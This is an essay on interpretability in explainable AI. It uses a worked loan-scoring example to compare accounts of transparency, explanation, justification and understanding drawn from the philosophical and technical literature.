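# Interpretability as Understanding: Transparency, Explanation and Justification of Automated Decisions

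## What can be asked about an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes, or that relies heavily on a model's output. Lenders and employers use such models, as do hospitals that rank patients for transplants. Many of these models are hard to understand, even for the people who built them. Research on explaining them grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s under the name explainable AI. *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) reports that the field produced 5,500 papers in 2024 but still has no agreement on what a valid explanation is.

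People who say they want to understand an automated decision can want different things. Some want transparency, meaning access to the system's inner workings, such as its code, rules and training data. Others want an explanation of why the system produced a certain outcome, or a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was acceptable by some moral, legal or professional standard. One proposal uses "interpretability" to cover all of these, so that a system is interpretable to the degree that the people concerned can understand what they need to about it, whatever its internals look like.

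### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every application with this rule:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments − 1 × open credit lines

The lender approves any application that scores 4 or more. An applicant earns €30,000 a year, and her file shows one missed payment and one open credit line. She scores 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Later the missed payment turns out to be a billing error. Without it she scores 6 − 0 − 1 = 5, which is enough for the loan.

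She could ask the lender how the system works. A full answer would give her the formula, the threshold of 4 and perhaps the data behind the formula. She could then calculate the score of anyone whose details she knew. But she might still not know what happened in her own case, because the formula does not include her file. If she believes she has never missed a payment, she will enter zero for missed payments, get a score of 5, and be more puzzled than before.

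Or she could ask why the lender refused her. One answer is that the missed payment took three points off her score, and without it she would have passed. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that people who ask such questions want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another. She wants to know why she was refused rather than approved, so the answer need only mention what kept her from a score of 4. There is still more than one correct answer, because an income of €40,000 would also have got her through, at 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. (Closing the credit line would only have brought her to 3.) A letter that mentioned only her income would be true, but it would steer her away from the error. This choice matters in practice because *Navigating Disagreement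 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a lender in the United States must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

An explanation can match the model's computation exactly and still rest on false information. "Your missed payment lowered your score by three points" correctly describes the computation even though the applicant missed no payment. Her file wrongly had a 1 in the missed-payment column, and the formula turned it into −3.

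The remaining question is whether the lender was right to refuse her. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that a rejected credit card applicant who asks "why?" is looking for reasons as well as causes. In the loan case, the lender may have to justify both the rule and this particular refusal. To justify the rule, the lender would have to show that it is reasonable for a single missed payment to weigh as much as €15,000 of income, and that the scores predict who repays. Even if the rule is defensible, the refusal can still be wrong if the lender applied the rule to a false record.

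Writers divide these questions differently. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, treats justifying the process, explaining the outcome and justifying the outcome as three distinct tasks within transparency. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" only for the use of a model on a whole population, and treat a complaint about one past decision as a matter of contestability, the possibility of challenging that decision. In their example, which is close to the billing error, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income, but the record may be out of date. Leslie's wider sense of justification suits the refused applicant better, since she wants to know whether the lender did right by her, and a general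 defence of the model would not settle that.

Miller's definition seems to allow a lender to justify a decision without explaining it, since a justification shows why the decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) compares this with what people expect from a judge, which is the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, rather than an account of her brain activity. Górski thinks a bank owes its customers the same. This seems right, provided the justification includes the facts of the case, as Górski requires. A lender might truthfully write that its policy is lawful, that it predicts default well and that independent experts have checked it. But unless the letter also mentions a missed payment, the applicant cannot spot the mistake.

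The applicant may want other things too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates factual explanations, which give the inputs that mattered, from normative ones, which give the reasons the standards are just. It adds actionable explanations, which set out how to correct or review the outcome, and institutional ones, which name the person who approved it and whoever supervises the judgment. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others, so the applicant could know exactly why she scored 2 but not know whom to write to.

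### Models, weights and black boxes

The scoring rule is a model, a procedure that turns information about a case into an output. Income, missed payments and credit lines are its features, the pieces of information it uses. The numbers 2, −3 and −1 are its weights, which set how far each feature moves the score and in which direction.

A person could pick these weights by hand, but in machine learning a computer finds them through a process called training. The developer starts with a table of past applicants, with one row for each person and columns for their features and whether they repaid. The training program makes predictions with some starting weights, compares them with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats these steps many times. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes a loan-risk system of this sort, built from earlier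 applicants' income, age, home address and repayment record. The developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but they don't normally choose the weights. So a developer can see every weight and still have little idea what most of them do.

This hardly matters with three weights. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes how to explain a prediction from such a model by multiplying each feature by its weight. For the applicant, this gives +6, −3 and −1. Leslie names the properties that make this possible. The effects are constant, so a missed payment lowers the result by three points at any income. Their direction never changes, so another missed payment can never help. And there are few enough effects to keep in mind at once.

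A large neural network has none of these properties. It passes the features through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sums. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview* states that no human being can follow the path from input to output. A missed payment has no fixed effect on the prediction. It might count heavily against one applicant and hardly affect another, depending on her income, the age of her accounts and many combinations of the two. This is why such networks are called "black boxes", a term that *ml definitions*, the same textbook's chapter on terms, uses for models that nobody can understand by looking at their parameters, the numbers set in training.

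Leslie observes that even a network with a hundred million parameters is formally a "mathematical glass box", because it consists of fixed operations that anyone with access could repeat step by step. But repeating the steps does not show what each one contributes to the result. Knowing the individual weights may not even be the right sort of knowledge. Zednik points out that networks often form internal representations of more abstract properties, which do not correspond to single weights and can matter more for explaining the system's behaviour.

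A very simple model, however, can be a black box to somebody. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything relevant to explaining what it does. By this standard, the three-weight rule is opaque to the applicant as long as the lender keeps it secret. It may stay opaque even after the lender discloses it. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, warn that the weights of even a simple linear model will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

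### One applicant or all of them

A second applicant earns €10,000 and has no missed payments and no credit lines. He also scores 2, and the lender refuses him too. The same rule gives both applicants the same score, but the reasons have nothing in common. He was refused because of his low income, and he would need to earn €20,000 to pass.

A local explanation describes why a person got a particular result, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. For the loan rule, the three weights are a complete global explanation. For a neural network, a global explanation might be an estimate of how strongly income affects the score on average over thousands of applicants.

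Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall but credit history decides a particular case, so an applicant who received only the global figures would draw the wrong conclusion about herself. Conversely, the refused applicant may learn everything about her own score and still not know whether the lender treats people with foreign birthplaces worse than others, which is the kind of thing an auditor has to find out. One can read both kinds of explanation directly from a model with three weights, but a neural network requires special methods for both, and those methods can fail in ways that multiplying by a weight cannot.

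### From score to refusal

A score of 2 leads to a refusal because somebody at the lender set the threshold at 4. Had they set it at 2, the same model and the same score would have got both applicants their loans. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical loan business, in which senior employees set the rule that turns the model's output into a decision, and the employee who deals with customers enters the data and passes on the result. The lender can also use the output to set the size of the loan or the interest rate.

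The people who use the output must also know what it means. In Zednik's example, the system returns a figure that the back office cannot use sensibly unless its staff know that 0.794 means a fairly high risk. (In the loan rule above, a high number is favourable instead.) Sometimes the lender buys the number from a scoring agency and relies heavily on it. Górski notes that when several firms share the work of building and running a system, each may know little about the parts it is not responsible for.

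Answering the applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", takes more than examining the model. The missed payment explains why she scored 2, but whether 2 is too low depends on how much risk of default the lender will accept, which can't be found in the model's weights.

### Who is asking

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the lender decides about. The loan officer operates the system, under managers who set the threshold. A developer at the lender or another firm built it. An auditor may examine it for errors or bias, and a regulator must determine whether the lender follows the law. Tomsett and colleagues also include the earlier applicants whose records are in the training data. All of these people are stakeholders, meaning they have some claim to understand the system.

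"Interpretable" may mean something different for each of them, because they have different things to do. Zednik's bank teller has to know to enter a date of birth with the year first. The developer needs to know the variables inside the model in order to change them, and the examiner needs to know whether a foreign place of birth raises the risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, and she is the person best placed to notice if one is false. The developer may need only a printout of the weights and the applicant only a plain letter, and neither document may be of use to the other person. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) counts an explanation as meaningful for a role when it answers the questions that role legitimately needs answered. But roles are only a rough guide. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which tested its own scheme on 58 papers, objects that sorting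 people by role confuses what they know with what they need. An applicant may be a statistician, for example. The parties also don't always want each other to understand the system. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's worry that applicants who understand it too well will game it. If interpretability depends so much on who is asking, it may not be a property of the model at all, though researchers disagree about this.

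## Is interpretability a property of the model or of the people who must understand it?

Many researchers would call the three-weight loan rule interpretable without asking who has to read it, because they see interpretability as a property of the model. Others hold that only explanations can be interpretable, or that the word describes how well a particular person can understand a particular system. A lender that wants more interpretability would act differently under each view. If interpretability belongs to the model, the lender should build a simpler one. If it belongs to explanations, the lender can keep its model and write better letters. If it also depends on the reader, the lender has to find out whether applicants understand what it sends them.

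### Simple models

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that few papers calling models interpretable defined the term. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and clues about causes, and they attributed it to different features of models. He concludes that the word covers several ideas and that anyone who uses it should pick one. One of these ideas is transparency, which means that a person can understand the model as a whole, its individual parts or the way it learns. The strictest version requires that a person be able to work through every step of the calculation, from the inputs and weights, in a reasonable time. The loan rule easily meets this standard, but a linear model with thousands of features does not. Lipton observes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a linear model of that size.

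He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also treats interpretability as a property of the model. She wants developers in fields such as criminal justice and medicine to build models that people can understand directly, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether her own case is one of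 them.

Rudin thinks the usual objection to simple models, that they predict less well, is often false when the data consist of meaningful features, as loan records do. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes in more than 130 factors and that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions. She reports that a list of three rules is equally accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

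Rudin's account of interpretable models, however, also refers to the people who use them. She thinks there can be no all-purpose definition, because what counts as interpretable varies between fields. She writes that developers usually restrict the form of such a model so that it is "useful to someone" or respects known facts about its subject, for example that risk should never fall as missed payments rise. She favours models with few features because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Lipton's strict test also refers to a person and a reasonable time. Both accounts pick out features of models by what people can do with them. This suggests that interpretability depends partly on who must understand the model, just as whether a suitcase is portable depends on both its weight and who has to carry it.

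### Explanations that people can follow

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defines interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems or their operations. An explanation is interpretable if a decision subject can understand it, often because it uses the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires. He imagines a city council that bans tall buildings. Like Górski's judge, the council would do better to give its reasons than to publish scans of its members' brains. It could say that it wants to preserve local recreation areas and believes the ban is necessary to protect them. Residents can use this short statement to judge whether the ban was reasonable. Zerilli thinks explanations of automated decisions can often work the same way, provided they also help people predict the system's behaviour. A network that nobody can follow could therefore still have interpretable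 explanations.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, begin by separating explanation from understanding. They discuss a neural network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. When a hospital tried it in its clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. On a classic philosophical account, one explains an event by deducing it from a law-like statement and the facts of the case. Anyone with access to the network can do this by listing the numbers that encode the image and the weight on every connection, adding the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and deriving the result "dense". A radiologist could not understand this explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is a real one and that a bigger network would not make it less so, since a long deduction is still a deduction. They say the same of statistical,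 causal and mechanistic explanations.

They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to explain less. Suppose a network has learned to return a number's absolute value, h(x) = |x|. Someone who only has to explain its results for positive numbers can use f(x) = x, which is simpler and exactly right in that range. Another way is to replace the network with a simpler function whose outputs stay close to the network's. A third is to restate the explanation in an equivalent but more familiar form, much as one might translate a sentence. In the loan case, the formula and the applicant's file already explain her score of 2. Telling her that she would have passed without the missed payment is an interpretation, because it leaves out the parts of the rule that did not matter to her.

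Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, find this use of words artificial. Computer scientists who want a more interpretable model want to understand the model. They do not usually have an explanation that they would like to improve. This objection is partly about vocabulary. A more serious problem with placing interpretability in explanations alone is that what makes an explanation understandable depends partly on the reader. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, and they accept that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding what makes an explanation understandable. They note that a radiologist may not understand what the network's engineer understands. Zerilli's definition includes the reader, since it mentions the decision subject.

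### A system and a person

Other definitions mention the person explicitly. Beisbart and Räz quote a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, who call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". This covers both simple models and black boxes with good explanations, but "a human" could be anybody, including the person who built the system. Miller adds the setting, describing interpretability as how well a human could understand the decisions in the given context. Tomsett and colleagues go furthest, defining interpretability as the level to which a given agent gains, and can use, the information that the system's explanations and transparency provide. By this definition, a system would have low interpretability for an applicant who can repeat the reason for her refusal but cannot use it.

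Leslie's 2019 guide has the widest notion of interpretability, because it includes moral justification as well as an account of how the system works. But if only justified systems were interpretable, a rule that refused everyone born abroad would count as uninterpretable because it is unjust, even though it is easy to understand. It makes more sense to require that people can understand the reasons offered for a decision and judge whether they are good ones. This rule meets that requirement, because people can understand it and see that it is unjust.

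For the refused loan, the definitions lead to different tests:

| Account | What is interpretable | What it would take in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, on transparency | The model | A person can work through the formula in a reasonable time |
| Rudin | The model | The formula is simple enough to be useful to someone, or respects known facts about lending |
| Zerilli | The explanation | The applicant can understand the letter |
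| Erasmus and colleagues | The explanation | Someone can turn the formula and her file into a plainer account |
| Biran and Cotton | The system | Some human can understand the rule, directly or from an explanation |
| Miller | The decision in its context | A person in that situation could understand the refusal |
| Tomsett and colleagues | The system, for a given agent | The applicant learns something from the letter or the formula and can use it |
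| Leslie | The system, including its moral justification | People can also understand and judge the reasons why the refusal was acceptable |

On the relational view, interpretability is a relation between a system and a person. One reason to hold this view is that the same model can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a radiologist. Both face the same weights, so the difference cannot lie in the weights. Another is that people give explanations to produce understanding, so a letter that leaves every applicant as puzzled as before has failed, even if it is accurate. Because understanding is the goal, we have to define it and say who should understand what before we can judge whether a model is simple enough or an explanation good enough.

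Someone who prefers to speak of interpretable models could object to the first step. A novel in Finnish is readable even though most people cannot read it, because "readable" tacitly refers to people who know Finnish. Similarly, an interpretable model might be one that a competent person could follow. But a statistician and a loan applicant would disagree about which models are interpretable, so calling a model interpretable tells us little unless the developer specifies who counts as competent. Erasmus and colleagues would object to the second step, because they think an explanation remains one even if it helps nobody. But they agree that interpretation aims at understanding, which is enough for an argument about interpretability.

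The model still matters under the relational view. For a given group of readers, replacing a large network with three rules may improve understanding more than any letter could, and in that case Rudin's advice is right.

### Why Páez starts with understanding

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) makes the fullest philosophical case for starting with understanding rather than explanation. Páez argues that researchers who design explanations without an account of understanding have no well-defined goal, and he gives three reasons against the reverse order.

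His first reason is that explanation has a stricter truth requirement than understanding. Philosophers of science usually hold that explanation is factive, meaning that its statements must be true. Otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, would have explained the motion of the planets. Páez thinks explanations of black boxes cannot meet this condition. Even someone who has a deep network's training data, weights and structure cannot trace a particular decision to particular causes inside it, and developers add to the difficulty by introducing randomness into training. Understanding, he argues, can tolerate some inaccuracy. A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, and these inaccuracies help passengers understand the network, as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right.

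Erasmus and colleagues hold that true explanations are possible, and they seem to be right. Randomness during training affects a network's final weights, but once these are fixed, its output normally follows from them and the input, and one can write the deduction down. Shorter true explanations may also become available. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge researchers to use discovery strategies from the life sciences to work out how trained systems are organised as a whole. But a weaker version of Páez's point survives, because the complete explanation of a large network is too long for anyone to take in. Beisbart and Räz describe the resulting dilemma, in which an explanation of a deep network seems to be either too complicated to use or false. They suggest that one might still require explanations to be true but relax that requirement for understanding.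 People could then learn from a simplified model as long as they know where it goes wrong.

How much falsehood is acceptable depends on what the person needs. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, and so does not understand why it burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, yet the engineer can understand the collapse because the theory's errors are too small to matter to a bridge. The homeowner, however, is wrong about the cause of the fire, which is what he wanted to know. Similarly, a lender may round the figures in its letter to a refused applicant, but it has to get the cause right. A simplified model that attributed the refusal to her income instead of the missed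 payment would mislead her in the same way.

The second reason is the audience. Science students are supposed to become experts and master the best explanations in their field, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a black box to become a computer scientist, let alone the patient or prisoner. Researchers tend to forget this and write explanations for people like themselves. Miller warns that the experts who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user. Páez found few experiments that could correct their guesses. One found that credit-scoring rules worked better as tables than as decision trees or written rules, but all 51 participants were graduate business students. The audience is probably the strongest of Páez's reasons, because it holds whether or not explanations have to be true.

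The third is trust. A doctor may refuse to act on a clearly explained prediction from a model with a long record of accuracy, while a colleague with the same information goes ahead. Páez points out that trust involves a decision to accept an output and act on it, which also depends on people's goals, interests, resources and tolerance for risk. A better explanation therefore need not produce more trust. This is true, but it supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because if trust depends on so much besides what people know, it is only loosely connected to understanding as well. The more useful lesson is that a lender cannot show that its explanations work by showing that its customers trust it.

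Páez also distinguishes understanding why something happened from understanding a whole system, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Understanding a system means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Someone who has learned from the news that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but he does not understand why unless he can say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Answering such questions requires some knowledge of how the atmosphere works, so Páez concludes that understanding why is a local form of understanding a system.

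On this view, the loan applicant does not understand her refusal if she has only the phrase "missed payment". She also needs to know a small piece of the lender's rule, that the missed payment took three points off her score, and that she was two points short. Páez thinks it is not enough to learn which outputs tend to follow which inputs, because that amounts to trusting the model like an oracle. The patterns might fail on new data, and if the model did harm, nobody could say why. He accepts that people don't need to understand the mechanism behind a film recommendation. It is harder to say how much of the mechanism a loan applicant needs to understand, but it is surely less than an auditor does.

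### Does anyone need interpretability?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature makes a model interpretable. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, lists some things people might be supposed to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that led to it, or the reasons that justify it. Explaining one of these may not explain another. In Krishnan's example, a person who is asked why she gave an answer describes how her neurons are firing, which doesn't give her reasons.

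This is a good objection to using the word "interpretable" without qualification. The relational view can answer it by specifying who must understand what, and for what purpose. For example, "Can this applicant tell which entry in her file lowered her score?" has a clear answer, even though "Is this model interpretable?" may not. Lipton similarly advises fixing a definition before making a claim.

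Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justification or non-discrimination, and can often achieve those goals by other means. On this view, those who describe the lack of interpretability as the problem have mistaken one possible solution for the problem. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model penalises foreign-born applicants. Without understanding any of the model's weights, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the place of birth and compare the scores. She can also compare refusal rates, in case the model uses something like a postcode as a stand-in. Grote (2023) argues similarly about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it may prevent models from remaining reliable beyond the data they learned from, or clinicians from making good decisions with them.

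Erasmus and colleagues find this argument compelling but do not think it makes defining interpretability pointless. Krishnan writes that she has made no decisive case for abandoning the concept. Beisbart and Räz offer a more substantial reply. They suggest that interpretability might have some value of its own and might also resemble money, which is worth having because it serves many ends. The comparison with money fits the refused applicant well. At first she does not know whether she was refused because of an error, discrimination or a lender's strict but fair standards, so she cannot choose a test designed for one of them. When she learns that she was refused because of a missed payment, she knows what to check. Krishnan's advice is sound for the auditor, who already had a definite question.

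The reply to Krishnan's first argument also strengthens her case for dropping the word "interpretability". Once every claim about interpretability has to name a person and a purpose, one could often just talk about the purpose. The word is hardest to drop where understanding is part of what a person is owed. Beisbart and Räz think that people who invoke a right to an explanation mostly want the reasons that justify the decision, but that giving those reasons requires explaining the decision to some extent. If they are right, no test that an auditor carries out on an applicant's behalf could fully replace explaining the decision to her.

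### Who sets the standard?

A definition that depends on the audience also looks easy to abuse. A lender might decide that applicants need to know only that their score was below the threshold, send them a one-line letter saying so, and call its system interpretable because nearly all of them say the letter was clear. Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares them to admissions officers who hide racial or gender discrimination by crediting applicants with "leadership" or "originality". Páez, despite his interest in audiences, also warns against misleadingly simple explanations.

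The best reply is that feeling you understand is different from understanding. Beisbart and Räz note that hindsight and overconfidence distort the feeling, which is why philosophers try to define understanding without it. The lender's survey therefore proves little unless it shows that applicants can do something with the letter, such as notice a false entry in their file. Beisbart and Räz add that people may care about different questions, but that whether someone has properly dealt with a given question is a matter of fact. An applicant who reads "Your score was below the threshold" cannot learn from that sentence which entry put it there, however satisfied she is with the letter.

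This still leaves open which questions the lender has to answer. It cannot be every question that someone would like answered. Tomsett and colleagues describe a military system that helps to recognise targets. A target might well want to know how to avoid detection, but few people would call the system defective because he cannot interpret it. The choice cannot be left to the lender alone either, since it may prefer applicants who understand less. Somebody has to make a moral or legal judgment about what applicants are entitled to understand, and a definition of interpretability does not contain that judgment.

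On the relational view, training people can also make a system more interpretable without changing the system. If a bank sent its loan officers on a week's course and they understood its network's outputs better afterwards, the network would have become more interpretable to them, just as a suitcase becomes more portable to someone who gets stronger. This is a good solution for staff and auditors, since learning to use their tools is part of their job, but no course can teach what nobody yet knows about a network.

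Training is a much worse answer for decision subjects. A loan applicant did not choose the lender's model, and she should not have to study statistics to find out why she was refused. The standard for her should be whether people can understand the explanation with the knowledge and time they already have. Páez complains that researchers had entirely neglected time, and that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people needed to understand the result. But applicants differ, and some struggle to read a formal letter. A lender could test its letter and truthfully report that eight applicants in ten understood it. That would not settle whether eight in ten is enough, and the lender has an interest in saying that it is.

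## What must a person be able to do to count as understanding a decision system?

Before a lender can test whether applicants understand its letters, it has to decide what counts as understanding. Applicants' feeling that they understand is a poor guide, and their understanding can't be observed directly. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose looking at what people can do. On their account, someone who understands some aspect of a system typically has one or more related abilities, such as telling when the system's output is wrong or predicting what it will do next.

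They offer this as a concept that researchers can use, not as a definition of understanding in general. They require it to make sense to all the disciplines involved, distinguish the different ways people need to understand a system, allow measurement, and help explain how understanding serves aims such as fairness.

For the first condition, they point out that several disciplines already describe understanding through abilities. The philosopher Alison Hills lists following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering to creating. Researchers who study how people work with machines ask whether operators perceive their surroundings, comprehend them and can predict what will happen next. This agreement suggests that people from these fields could work with the same concept. It is weaker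 evidence for the condition than it looks, though, because teachers may test abilities only because they have nothing else to test.

### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues sort the abilities into six clusters, and the refused loan can illustrate all of them. The applicant scored 2 instead of the 4 she needed because a billing error appeared as a missed payment.

The least demanding ability is recognising, which means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The applicant recognises her result if she knows that 2 is a score, that higher scores are better and that the lender has refused her. People can fail even at this. Speith and colleagues mention vectors, correlation tables and heat maps, which may mean nothing to a layperson without good labels. A plain letter can also confuse an applicant who does not know whether an unused credit card counts as an "open credit line". *The Feature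 Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reports that stakeholders want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour, including how each feature was measured and what values it can take.

Assessing means judging accurately when something about the system is inadequate. The applicant can do this if she sees "missed payments: 1" in the letter and knows that she has paid every bill. A person who thinks that every refusal is a mistake is not assessing the system, even though she will sometimes be right.

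A person can predict a system's decisions if she can reliably estimate, at least roughly, what it will do with a given input. Suppose the applicant's brother earns €40,000 and has one missed payment and two credit lines. If she can predict the lender's decisions, she will expect a refusal, because he scores 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. Assessing decisions does not require this ability, because she can notice a bad decision without having predicted it.

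Intervening means acting on a system to achieve a goal, so it involves reasoning backwards from the desired result to the changes that would produce it. The applicant can change the input by getting the billing error corrected, which will bring her score to 5. A developer can change the rule. To let through applicants with a file like hers, he would have to cut the penalty for a missed payment from three points to one, since a penalty of two would still leave them at 3.

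Explaining means giving the causes of an outcome or describing how a system's parts work together. "The missed payment cost you three points" is a partial explanation, while a complete one would also give the formula, the threshold and the rest of the file. Speith and colleagues put explaining on the same level as intervening. One person may know which entry to change but not be able to say why it matters, while another may be able to explain why but lack the technical skill to change anything.

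The most demanding ability is designing, which means being able to specify which components a system needs and how they must fit together to meet certain requirements. An analyst at the lender would have this ability if she could choose the features, weights and threshold from scratch and show that the resulting rule was accurate and fair. Training a deep neural network does not count, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested designing, but they think developers test it in practice by building simple models of the kind Rudin recommends.

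### Why higher is not always better

Speith and colleagues draw these abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, but they say this order only tends to hold, partly because how difficult an ability is depends on the task. For example, assessing whether a single decision relied on the applicant's birthplace may be easier than assessing whether the system treats everyone fairly.

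Another reason is that people can have a higher ability without a lower one. The lender's developer can explain exactly how the applicant's file produced a score of 2, but he cannot tell that the refusal was a mistake because he does not know about the billing error. The applicant can tell that it was a mistake without the formula.

This example also shows that it is hard to rank people by how much they understand. Speith and colleagues suggest that the higher abilities tend to go with higher degrees of understanding. That may hold for two people who want to know the same thing. But the developer understands the calculation and the applicant understands what is wrong with the result, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to understand more. Listing what each of them can and cannot do is more informative.

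For the same reason, Speith and colleagues think explanations should produce whatever form of understanding the purpose requires, which is not always the one at the top of the pyramid. The purpose can change even for one person. Their example is April, an imaginary applicant in a company's automated hiring process, who never needs to be able to design the system. Before she applies, it may be enough for her to predict whether she will get an interview. If the company rejects her, she needs to know what to change before the next round. If she suspects discrimination, she has to assess whether the rejection was appropriate, which may require a manager who can explain it to her.

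### What understanding is for

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) examine these purposes more closely in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* They found more than 100 publications that recommend explainable AI to achieve aims such as accuracy, fairness, privacy or trust. In their model, a method supplies explanatory information, people use it to understand the system better, and their understanding then affects how far they achieve their aims. Circumstances influence the last two steps. For example, a person in a hurry may learn less from the same letter, and a decision with high stakes may call for more understanding.

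The model helps identify where an explanation has failed. The lender's letter might leave out the missed payment, in which case the failure is in the information. It might mention the payment in terms that the applicant cannot follow. Or she might understand the letter perfectly but have nobody to complain to, which rewriting the letter would not fix.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying an aim. If people want a fair system, the aim is substantially satisfied when the system is fair, and epistemically satisfied when they can tell whether it is. Either can happen without the other. The lender's rule might treat foreign-born applicants fairly even though none of them can find this out. Or an auditor might learn enough about the rule to establish that it discriminates, but the rule will stay unfair until someone changes it.

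Explanations mainly add to what people know, and for some aims that knowledge also helps achieve the aim. A loan officer who understands a score can decide more independently and judge how independent she is. But a person who learns where a system goes wrong can better judge how far to trust it, and may end up trusting it less. That is a good result if she trusted it too much, but it will disappoint a lender that published explanations to win people's confidence. People's aims can also conflict. Langer and colleagues cite one of their own earlier studies, in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. A regulator might consider this a success even if the employer considers it a failure.

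Most of the publications they found only claimed that explanations serve such aims, and few tested the claim. Researchers can therefore use the model to decide what to measure, but it does not prove that the links hold.

Krishnan, whose doubts about interpretability also apply here, would skip the middle step and work on the aims directly. Speith and colleagues reply that the same gaps in understanding hinder many aims, so it makes sense to describe them once. If applicants can spot a false entry in their files, for instance, this helps with accuracy, fairness and complaints. Speith and colleagues concede that their position may be closer to Krishnan's than it seems, since they too care about what people need to know for a given purpose and leave open what understanding ultimately is.

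### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide understanding into comprehension ("knowing that"), which is knowledge a person can put into words, and enabledness ("knowing how"), which is the ability to do or decide something. Both can be shallow or deep. Many native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" rather than "I read" but could not explain the difference, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. A student who can recite the rule but makes mistakes in conversation comprehends the rule better than they can apply it. People with a good deal of both can use what they know flexibly to pursue their own goals, which Buschmeier and colleagues call agency.

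They apply this to a bank's website that answers questions about loans. A client who knows little about lending enters her income, her credit score and the loan she wants, and the system refuses her. She then asks how the result would change with a different income, amount or repayment period. She learns that the inputs can depend on one another, and that small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. The loan rule has a similar feature. The refused applicant would score 3 if she either earned €5,000 more or closed her credit line. If she did both, she would score 7 − 3 − 0 = 4 and get the loan.

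By trying out such changes, the client gets better at predicting the system's decisions and learns which loans she could get. But many real clients would not know how to ask such questions or interpret the answers. Buschmeier and colleagues assume that the client already knows how, and they acknowledge that this leaves her solely responsible for reaching an understanding.

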